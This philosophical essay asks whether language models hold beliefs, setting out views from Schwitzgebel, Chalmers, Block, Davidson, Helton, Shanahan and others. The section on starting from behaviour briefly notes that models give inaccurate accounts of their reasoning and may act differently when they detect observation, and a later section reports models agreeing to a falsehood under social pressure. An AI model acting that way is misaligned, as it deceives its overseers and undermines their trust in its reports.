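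Philosophers disagree about what counts as the surface. Behaviourists include only outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience, such as a feeling of revulsion, and dispositions to draw conclusions and form intentions. He excludes neural states and the low-level organisation of the mind. Because it includes experience, his theory of belief is a strong reading, under which a machine with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

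He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile they will want to say what a machine "thinks", so he introduces the term "belief*" (with an asterisk) for belief without any conscious aspect. A language model has the belief* that p if, roughly:

1. it consistently gives p as its answer when someone asks about p;
2. it often writes p, or something consistent with p, where p is relevant to another question;
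3. it rarely denies p, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from p;
4. it commonly draws conclusions from p together with its other beliefs*, when those conclusions matter to what it is writing;
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against p.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then said the element has atomic number 27, listed iron as number 26, and finally gave the correct answer, cobalt. He concluded that such models probably had no belief* about this, but came close enough to having beliefs* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Current models are far more capable, but the same conditions for belief* apply to them. Schwitzgebel deliberately keeps these conditions vague and thinks a model need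 only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand.

Beliefs* can be false. Suppose a nursing robot puts a patient's pills in a drawer and somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. We can explain this by saying the robot believed* the pills were still there. This explanation does not depend on whether the robot has experiences. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk.

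### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" also lets people discuss what a model believes without first agreeing on what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the language models we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which he attributes to something tied to a particular conversation. He leaves open whether they have real beliefs.

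Schwitzgebel defines belief* by taking his theory of what real belief requires and removing consciousness. Chalmers's term, quasi-belief, does not depend on any theory of real belief, so people can use it whether they think belief requires a body, an inner sentence or only the behaviour itself.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that we must eventually determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. His example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist by turning key words from what people typed into questions. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person, but to Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree. Chalmers could answer that the interpretation fits ELIZA for only a few lines, because its replies soon stop making sense as those of somebody curious.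 But this answer still makes the difference one of degree, which Congdon finds hard to accept.

### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism" and test how much of a model's writing it can explain. When a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare because the author used it to refer to him. The view can also explain some new sentences. A program could replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another chosen at random and produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Nobody may have thought of that sentence before, but people still supplied the meaning of its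 words and the way they fit together.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though the model's training data is unlikely to contain anyone calling him that. A library cannot produce a new name that refers to someone, because every name in its books already refers to whatever their authors meant.

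A defender of bibliotechnism might say that the reference comes from someone else's intentions, such as those of the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by accident. They think "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre, even though no user had intended anything. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader of the answer. But a reader could also make sense of the same words if the wind had blown them into the sand, and then the words would not refer to anybody.

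It is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, if that supposition explains the model's behaviour well, the model has the intention, along with beliefs and desires. A good explanation must be simple relative to its accuracy and must predict what would happen in many other circumstances. Gravity, for example, explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is as simple and predicts more. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, though they do not claim that interpretationism is true.

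Such an explanation has to cover much more behaviour than one conversation. Much of the description would also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the model meant Robespierre, then each time somebody reruns the conversation from that point, it should say that Starlight was born in Arras. If it sometimes gave Saint-Just's birthplace instead, the name would not have referred to a definite person, and the supposed intention would explain much less. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. They assume that models can do this and leave the testing to others.

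### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, offer a more direct argument. In the part that concerns belief, it runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and correctly answers questions, such as what the capital of France is.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

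They argue by similar steps that ChatGPT has intentions and goals and that it reasons, and they conclude that it is a full cognitive agent. They treat a model's answers as evidence of belief, as we treat a student's exam answers as evidence of what the student knows, but they do not hold that belief consists in behaviour. Somebody who thinks that beliefs are inner states could therefore accept the whole argument.

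Most critics will object to the first premise and say that ChatGPT only seems to understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at recognising minds, and they estimate the success rate at well above 99%. People do not mistake refrigerators for thinkers or their neighbours for mindless objects, and even ELIZA did not fool people for long. Many people who talk to chatbots judge that the chatbots understand and answer questions, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should accept this judgement unless there is evidence against it.

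Our high success rate at recognising minds comes mostly from easy cases, such as judging that a refrigerator has none. A cashier who never mistakes a bus ticket for a banknote may still accept a good forgery. Language models are a harder case because training has made them write as people write. We might judge them well too, but our success in easy cases is little evidence that we do.

### Starting from behaviour

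Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers looking for beliefs inside a model should start from its behaviour in many different settings, instead of choosing a candidate state and checking whether it has the features of a belief, as they often do. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and build the defence on it, without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to fit with the rest of the case, just as a belief would. We can tell the two apart by changing the situation, because a belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes.

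Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can draw this distinction, because researchers train them to separate true sentences from false ones without varying the stakes. They borrow a comparison from neuroscientists, who argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather by itself. One has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

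This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, but a weaker one for putting behaviour first, since researchers could also run a probe while they vary the stakes. Behaviour can also mislead. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models give inaccurate reports of how they reached an answer and may act differently when they detect observation. Friedman and Duede do not reject research on models' internals, but they think many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, can be answered without deciding whether it has beliefs.

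### The thermostat

The most common objection to the behavioural view is that it gives beliefs to too many things. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", supplied the standard example himself. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, attributes three beliefs to a simple thermostat, along with the goal that the room should be OK:

| Temperature | Belief | Action |
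|---|---|---|
| A degree above the setting | The room is too hot | Turn the heat off |
| A degree below the setting | The room is too cold | Turn the heat on |
| In between | The room is OK | Leave the heat as it is |

McCarthy based attributions of belief on more than behaviour. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and set standards for a good choice of B. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include obvious consequences of one another, and change in reasonable ways as the machine takes in information. Together with the machine's goals, they should explain what it does. We should also attribute no more beliefs than we need, so we should attribute none to stones. But his standards do not require the machine to contain anything like a sentence, and a thermostat meets them well enough.

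McCarthy also distinguished between legitimate and useful attributions of belief. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate, but we seldom need to, because we understand thermostats without it. It can still help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was too cold there, but the fault was a stuck valve.

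In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that any theory that gives a thermostat beliefs is thereby refuted. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he saw nothing in a thermostat that could be any of these. McCarthy replied that he had never meant to attribute beliefs to all machinery, only to systems where doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about them. For instance, one might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot.

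### The lookup table

A thermostat does very little, so a defender of the behavioural view can exclude it by demanding richer behaviour. Ned Block's counterexample from 1981 behaves as richly as a person does. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are always sensible. To keep the replies coherent, they choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. The machine then works like this:

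1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently. He rules out one kind of processing and doesn't claim to know what all intelligent processing has in common.

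Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to belief. If Aunt Bertha thinks that her nephew is lazy, the machine will say so when asked, draw the expected conclusions and stand by them for the whole hour. It would meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, at least for that long. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that we don't need to know about the machine's inner processes, because its linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence. Block would presumably respond by asking the programmers to fix whatever gives it away. When critics pointed out that the machine could not discuss recent events, he suggested that it could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years.

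Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge types only 30 sentences in the hour and has only 1,000 to choose from each time. The number of possible conversations is then

1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real system that replied this well to so many conversations would have to produce its replies by some more general method. The example still matters to interpretationists and superficialists, because they say what belief is, and a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too.

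### Replies and their costs

McCarthy replies by accepting that thermostats have beliefs, though very minimal ones. This is consistent, but it means that saying a language model has beliefs tells us almost nothing about it. We would also need to know how many beliefs it has, how it combines them and what it can do with them, since these are the ways models differ from thermostats.

Interpretationists can instead attribute beliefs only where this improves our predictions. That excludes the thermostat, since a rule about temperatures already predicts everything it does. But what helps with prediction depends on who is predicting. In 1971, a chess player had to treat the computer as a believer, but today anyone could run the same program step by step on a laptop. It would be odd if the old computer had lost its beliefs as a result. Lederman and Mahowald avoid this problem by comparing explanations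 rather than observers, but they then need some way to measure how simple an explanation is and to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity. Block's machine also still counts as a believer on this view, because by far the simplest way to predict its replies is to ask what Aunt Bertha would say.

Another possible requirement is that a system use the same belief flexibly, in many tasks. A thermostat fails because each of its beliefs leads to only one action. Schwitzgebel's conditions on inference have a similar effect. But any line between flexible and inflexible use is somewhat arbitrary. A strict one would exclude Dennett's chess computer, which only plays chess, and perhaps some animals. It would not exclude Block's machine, which can talk about anything.

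We can exclude Block's machine only by looking inside it, which means giving up the claim that behaviour alone settles what a system believes. Cappelen and Dever never made that claim, so this does not undermine their view. They compare Block's machine to the possibility that a man standing over a corpse with a knife is innocent. The possibility does not clear him, though proof of an innocent explanation would. Similarly, a model's answers remain good evidence of belief unless someone shows that the model works in a way that rules belief out. We can be sure that current models do not contain Block's table. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has about 70 billion weights, or roughly 10¹² bits at the usual 16 bits each, far too few to store 10⁹⁰ conversations. This leaves open how much a model relies on smaller tables of memorised answers.

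### Alike in behaviour, different inside

Two programs could give the same answer to every question about the Eiffel Tower but store the information differently. The first stores the tower's city once, as "Paris", and looks it up whenever a question depends on it, such as which airport to fly to, which currency to bring or which river is nearby. The second stores a separate, complete answer to each question.

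An interpretationist who goes by behaviour alone must say that both programs believe the tower is in Paris or that neither does. A representationalist can say that only the first does, because only the first has a state that carries the information and guides all the answers that depend on it. If an engineer changes the first program's entry to "Rome", its answers about the airport, the currency and the river all change, whereas changing the second program's answer about the airport leaves its other answers as they were. Defenders of the behavioural view can admit that this difference is real, but they deny that it is a difference in belief, because it shows up only when someone alters the programs and never in how they answer questions.

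The two views agree about cases where the inner state is present but the behaviour is missing. Schwitzgebel describes a being that is as similar to us inside as possible but has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees or criticise them, and says it does not find them hideous. A representationalist on the weak reading would say the same, because an inner state that guides nothing fails the use condition.

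Schwitzgebel argues that a difference in inner architecture should not affect whether someone counts as having a belief. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons exactly as she does, but because his inner architecture is different, we say he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, because that is what matters when we choose them a birthday present. That word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves", and Schwitzgebel thinks its meaning is what we should have meant by "belief" all along.

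This is persuasive for friends because we have no reason to edit their brains. But engineers do edit neural networks, and they need to know whether correcting a model's answer to one question will also correct its answers to related ones, so the difference between the two programs matters a lot to them. Real networks may fall somewhere between the two programs, because the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found could leave some answers unchanged after an edit.

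## The view that belief requires more than a functional state

Many philosophers think the weak reading attributes beliefs too readily, whether one looks for them inside a network or in its behaviour. They accept that beliefs carry information and guide behaviour, but hold that a belief must also meet further requirements. Some of these requirements would rule out beliefs in every neural network in use today. Several would also rule out beliefs in dogs or babies, or exclude some of what adults think.

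### A part in reasoning

The psychologist Bela Julesz showed people two grids of random black and white dots, one to each eye. When the grids were identical, people saw a flat pattern. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one grid, the patch appeared in front of or behind the rest. Neither grid contains any sign of depth by itself, so the visual system must work out depth from the small mismatch between the two images.

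In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) considers the state that records this mismatch. Suppose it represents that a certain dot falls slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot on the right. The state carries that information, and it affects what the viewer says about the patch in a way that suits the dot's position. So it meets all three conditions of the weak reading. But hardly any viewer has beliefs about where dots fall on their retinas. Stich calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning that they help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

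Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs. People have no conscious access to the states, and the states play almost no part in reasoning. A belief can lead to almost any other belief when combined with suitable further beliefs. He illustrates this with grammar. Suppose that the part of the mind that handles speech stores a certain rule, r, and that an English speaker comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who also believes r will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but an ordinary speaker won't, even though she relies on r whenever she talks.

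The philosopher Gilbert Harman had reached the opposite conclusion, that the stimulation of the retina is itself a belief. He held that perception involves inference starting at the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inference. Stich grants that inference may start there, but denies that only beliefs take part in it. If we called every state that takes part in inference a belief, we would need a new word for the ones we can reason with freely.

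A language model probably contains states of both kinds. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model writes "are" because of an internal marker of plurality, which resembles a speaker's stored grammar. Suppose a user adds, "If the subject of that sentence was plural, reply in French." A current chatbot can follow this instruction, but it may work out the answer again without using that marker. Researchers could test this by changing the marker to singular. If the verb changed and the reply still came in French, the marker would look subdoxastic.

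Facts about the world may be better connected. The activation that Lincroft and colleagues copied from "Tower" to "Colosseum" made a model write "Paris". The case for calling it a belief would be much stronger if copying it also changed the model's answers about the nearest airport and the local currency. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, which gives some behavioural reason to expect such connections in them. Models can also reason in writing. Once a model has written that the tower is in Paris, it can draw on that sentence in everything it writes afterward, much as the linguist can draw on her belief in r.

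People's beliefs are not perfectly integrated. Someone can know that the shops close on public holidays and that Monday is one, and still set out on Monday to buy milk. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words and the states behind their non-verbal behaviour are both imperfectly integrated, and so are equally good candidates for belief. This is a good reason not to demand complete integration. But the state that records the mismatch between the dots is even less integrated, because it contributes to hardly anything except judgments about how things look.

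### The idea of being wrong

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat toward an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and stands barking at the foot of the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak.

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues that we have no good grounds for saying so. Part of his case is that beliefs, desires and intentions come only as a set. A creature with a belief about a tree should have other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they can burn, and it is hard to say which of these a dog has. His main argument has two steps:

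1. To have a belief, one must understand that beliefs can be false.
2. To understand that, one must communicate with others in a language.

Davidson supports the first step with the example of surprise. Someone who thinks there is a coin in their pocket, and finds the pocket empty, notices that what they believed differs from how things are. Davidson thinks a creature that can't notice such a difference has no beliefs.

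For the second step, he appeals to what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond both to an object and to each other's responses to it. Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it, but it could not get the idea that it had made one.

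Davidson may not have meant to deny that animals think. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as claiming only that we could never confirm that they do. Davidson was also cautious about machines, declining to say whether anything besides how computers come into existence keeps them from being rational.

The delivery robot fails Davidson's test because it has no language. A chatbot does much better, since it can explain what a mistake is, distinguish what a character in a story believes from what is true in the story, and correct its own answers. A coding agent and a programmer even do something like triangulation when they look at the same failed test and disagree about which line caused it. A follower of Davidson could answer that the chatbot has only learned how people talk about mistakes. But if we accept its talk as genuine, a chatbot comes closer to belief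 on this account than Malcolm's dog does.

The argument's first step is its weak point. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it will stop barking at the oak. It can correct its behaviour in this way when it gets better information, without thinking about its own error. It is hard to say exactly what the dog believes about trees, just as it is hard to say what the robot's unit represents, which might be a blocked door or a dark rectangle. But in both cases there may still be content, even if it is coarse. Understanding error lets a creature examine its beliefs and argue about them, but it must already have beliefs to do so.

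### The ability to change one's mind

Sheryl learns, on good evidence, that her local farmer's market takes place on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this view, although the rest of her mind works normally. The market moves to Sundays. Her friends tell her so, she sees the flyers, and she even visits the market on a Sunday by accident, yet every Friday she turns up with her shopping bags. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, concludes that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays. The argument runs:

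1. Anyone who believes p, and has strong and undefeated evidence that p is false, ought to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who ought to revise a mental state is able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So anyone who believes p, and has such evidence, is able to revise the belief.

Helton requires an ability to revise, not a strong tendency to do so, so stubborn people can still have beliefs. The ability must be one the person already has. A person who reads no Mandarin has no obligation to revise a view because of a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. But someone who cannot believe that a much-loved friend is a thief may still have an obligation to face the evidence, because the obstacle is affection, which is a mental state and not a missing skill.

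Whether a language model can revise its beliefs depends on what we take the believer to be. Suppose a chatbot's weights lead it to say that Missoula is the capital of Montana. A user shows it an official page naming Helena, and it says Helena for the rest of the conversation, but Missoula in the next one. It has revised its belief if the believer is the instance, meaning the model together with the text it is processing, but not if the believer is the model apart from any conversation, since nothing in that has changed. Engineers could retrain the weights, but once training has ended, this looks more like something done to the model than an ability it already has.

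Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, deny that even the change within a conversation is a response to reasons. They argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. An association, in their sense, changes with repeated experience or with reward and punishment, but not in response to argument. If lutefisk once made you vomit, the smell may still make you feel sick even after you learn that somebody had poisoned that dish. They compare further training on text to the slow fading of such a link, and training on human ratings to giving it the opposite value. They admit that chatting is harder to classify, but conclude that it is not rational persuasion either.

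The lutefisk example suggests a reply. If the user now tells the chatbot that the page about Helena was a hoax, it can withdraw the correction after a single sentence, whereas nausea does not respond to evidence this way. Models also change their answers for bad reasons. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got some models to agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by appealing to friendship, without giving any evidence. This counts against the models' reliability, but Helton's condition requires only that they be able to respond to evidence.

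The condition is open to question. Sheryl sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, plans her week around this and draws conclusions from it. Helton replies that none of this is enough for belief, because a geometry student can draw many conclusions from the supposition that some triangle has four sides without believing it. The weak reading can give a different explanation of why the student lacks the belief. The supposition depends on the exercise and not on how triangles are, so it carries no information about them. But Sheryl's state came from good evidence about the market and is of a type that normally tracks such things.

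One can also resist the first premise. Helton rejects a parallel norm, that people ought to *form* beliefs only on good evidence, because if people turned out to be unable to do this, the same style of argument would imply that they have no beliefs. But if we may restrict that norm to save ordinary beliefs, it is hard to see why we may not restrict the norm of revision to save Sheryl's. We could say that people ought to revise their beliefs where they can, and that Sheryl has a belief she can't revise.

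### Norms of belief

Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs under two common kinds of view about belief. The first kind holds that a real norm governs belief, for example that one ought not to believe what is false. The second holds that such a norm exists only in a trivial or conceptual sense, as the rules of chess are part of what chess is. Her argument does not apply to a third kind, which recognises no norms of belief at all.

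The way a language model works might matter here, because a model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with "The Earth is a disc" has done well at its initial training task. Later training on human ratings often penalises false answers, but a critic could say that the raters care about the truth while the model merely produces what they approve of.

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, disputes the idea that belief has norms of its own. The best formulation of such a norm, he thinks, is

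you may believe p if and only if p

People cannot follow this rule directly, since they would need to know whether p is true before they could tell whether they may believe it. It could still guide them indirectly, through rules such as believing something only if their informants are experts. A chatbot with a search tool can follow rules like that, for instance by preferring a medical journal to an anonymous forum.

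But Papineau denies that the norm has any force of its own. Doctors have an ordinary moral obligation to find out the truth about diseases, because their patients' health depends on it. A football fan has personal reasons to get the fixture list right. Nobody does anything wrong by having a false belief about how many blades of grass are on Papineau's lawn, if nothing depends on it. He compares calling a belief "unjustified" with calling a chess move "weak". Calling a move weak means it is a poor way to try to win. If a player has no reason to want to win, it doesn't follow that they ought to play differently.

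Papineau then imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose inner states track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as ours do, but who have no general rule that such states should be true. (He uses the word differently from Schwitzgebel, whose Jordan differs from us in his inner architecture.) It would be strange to deny that schmelievers have beliefs, since one who sees rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella.

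A false belief may still seem defective in a way that a false supposition does not. Papineau can explain this through biological function. Beliefs have the function of carrying information that helps desires select successful actions, so a false belief has failed to perform that function. This does not imply that we ought to have true beliefs, since evolution also gave us hormones whose function is to make us aggressive, and it doesn't follow that we ought to be aggressive. If a norm in the purely conceptual sense is no more than a function of this kind, training could give a network such a norm.

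### Contact with the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. She then gets the same answer from a simple chatbot. Bob could check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone who has been there, or going himself. The language model at the core of the chatbot can only calculate which words are likely to come next. It completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star" by the same process, although only the first completion states a fact.

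Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He points out that someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not know *that twinkle twinkle little*, which doesn't make sense. Having beliefs about the world requires being able to update them on evidence from the world, and a bare model has no access to such evidence.

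Shanahan is less strict about larger systems. In 2022 he was wary of models that take pictures as input, since a model might say "dog" only because the picture shows a kennel, and of robots that used a language model to choose among a few simple actions. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he meant to say when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what models really are. The word has its "natural home" among people and other animals that find things out by interacting with the world. If someone asks whether the pot over there is full, a simple chatbot can't go and look. He thinks the word becomes steadily more appropriate as engineers add vision, access to web pages, the ability to run programs and finally a body.

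Many of the systems people use now have several of these additions. A coding agent that expects a test to pass can check by running it, and if the test fails, the agent can read the error and rewrite the code. So Shanahan's objection applies mainly to text models without such additions, and even on his own account it gives little reason to deny that AI systems in general have beliefs.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument about plain text models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks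 how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that nothing can learn what language means from its form alone.

As a prediction about behaviour, the octopus argument has not held up, because current models give sensible advice about bears. They have, however, processed a vast amount of writing about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversation. A defender of the argument can say that a text model still connects words only with other words, but the people who wrote those texts had seen bears, so the texts carry information about them. Most people know where Burundi is only because they have read or heard it. Unlike a text model, they have seen and touched other things, and the model's lack of such experience may limit what it can represent, but it doesn't follow that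 it represents nothing. On the looser definition, researchers still have to check whether information about bears has reached the model's activations, because it can get lost on the way.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a related objection, arguing that since models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. But a training goal does not determine how a system meets it, and Goldstein and Levinstein's answer about functions applies here too, because representing the world can be a means of predicting text. This shows only that a model trained to predict words might come to represent the world. Shanahan held that the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth, a claim that researchers can test with probes and interventions.

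### A mind built like ours

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. Psychofunctionalists add that scientific psychology, not common sense, must determine which causes and effects matter. The argument resembles a familiar one about water. People could recognise water long before they knew its chemical composition, but a liquid with a different composition isn't water, even if it looks the same. Similarly, on this view, belief is whatever state psychologists discover underlies human believing, and a machine has beliefs only if it has a state of the same kind.

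Helton discusses a view, due to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that people automatically believe whatever they entertain and reject it only afterward, if at all. There is also evidence that people tend to hold on to beliefs they already have, and that conflict between their attitudes pushes them to change some of those attitudes. If regularities like these are part of what belief is, a network would need something similar to have beliefs, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if training had reproduced them all.

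Theories of human reasoning give conflicting results when we apply them to machines. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss one on which a mind makes inferences by applying built-in rules to the structure of its thoughts, so that "the chair is black" and "the couch is brown" can enter into the same inference because they have the same form. They cite evidence that language models have only limited structure of this sort. They also discuss Cameron Buckner's theory, which he designed to cover animals. Some lions have learned that a giraffe is safe to hunt when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's theory, a lioness makes an inference when she sees that a new scene resembles earlier ones and attacks. Neural networks are good at recognising similarities, so they are more likely to count as making inferences on this theory. Until psychologists agree on a theory, we can't learn much about machines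 from the requirement of inference.

There is also an objection of principle, close to the one Schwitzgebel made with Jordan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It would be odd to deny that he believes a field goal is worth three points merely because his mind is designed differently from ours. A psychofunctionalist could describe the human mind loosely enough to include Rudolfo, but looser descriptions fit more kinds of system, and a loose enough one is equivalent to the weak reading.

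### Consciousness

Stich's other mark of belief is access to consciousness. If we ask people whether p, and they believe it, they can normally say so, and they also have a characteristic experience of being aware that p. Stich allows exceptions for paralysis, secrecy and unconscious beliefs that some mechanism keeps out of awareness. He thinks we would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness.

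Chatbots can report much of the information they use, but no one knows whether they experience anything. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), some companies have trained their models to deny being conscious while others let them discuss it more openly, and there is little reason to take seriously what a model says about its own consciousness.

Some philosophers think a state can be about something only because of conscious experience. On their view, the numbers in a network represent Paris only as ink on a page does, because people interpret them that way. Goldstein and Levinstein mention such theories but focus on ones that explain representation in physical terms, since it is hard to say whether an AI has the relevant experiences. Anyone who thinks representation depends on consciousness should suspend judgment about whether machines have beliefs until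 they know whether machines are conscious.

Ordinary examples weaken the case for a consciousness requirement. Stored beliefs, such as Harry's about plaid ties, remain beliefs even during dreamless sleep. A defender can say that they *could* become conscious, but one of Stich's own examples suggests that what matters is a state's role in reasoning. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture and could not say why. Some of them might have become conscious of the difference in her pupils if asked about it, but Stich still hesitates to call the original state a belief because it plays so little part in reasoning.

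Schwitzgebel's belief* leaves out experience, so we can also consider the reverse case, a machine that has a belief* but no experiences. The machine might use the information that a patient is allergic to penicillin whenever it chose a drug, wrote to a doctor or planned a meal, and drop it if new test results contradicted it. Learning that the machine had no experiences would give us good reason to stop worrying that it could suffer, but no reason to change our predictions about which drugs it would choose or to stop telling it about the patient's allergies.

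### Babies, dogs and stubborn adults

One way to test these requirements is to apply them to creatures that most people think have beliefs. Some of the entries below are rough, particularly those about consciousness, which nobody can measure directly.

| Requirement | One-year-old child | Dog | Adult beliefs it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in reasoning | Partly | Partly | Beliefs people keep apart from the rest |
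| Language and the idea of error | No | No | None |
| Ability to revise | Yes | Yes | Fixed ideas such as Sheryl's |
| Sensitivity to a norm of truth | Doubtful | Doubtful | Those of people indifferent to truth |
| Contact with the world | Yes | Yes | None |
| Human-like architecture | Mostly | Partly | None |
| Consciousness | Probably | Probably | Any that cannot reach awareness |

A philosopher can accept the exclusions, and many read Davidson as accepting them for animals. But then they need another explanation of why the dog is barking at the oak, and that explanation will probably involve a state that represents the cat as being there. Children also seem to have beliefs before they understand what beliefs are. Stich observes that toddlers can agree that something is so but often can't answer "Do you believe that?"

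On the weak reading, belief therefore does not require language, special norms, human-like architecture or consciousness. These features matter in other ways. A creature that understands error can discuss its beliefs with others and take responsibility for them, and a conscious one may be able to suffer. The features distinguish kinds of believer, but a creature that lacks all of them can still have a state it uses to keep track of where the cat is.

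The weak reading is compatible with part of what Helton and Shanahan say. One unrevisable state, like Sheryl's, can count as a false belief because states of that type normally track the facts. But if none of a system's states ever responded to anything, they would carry no information about changing circumstances. The ability to revise therefore matters for the system as a whole, even if not for each belief. Contact with the world also matters because information has to reach the system, but it can arrive through other people's words.

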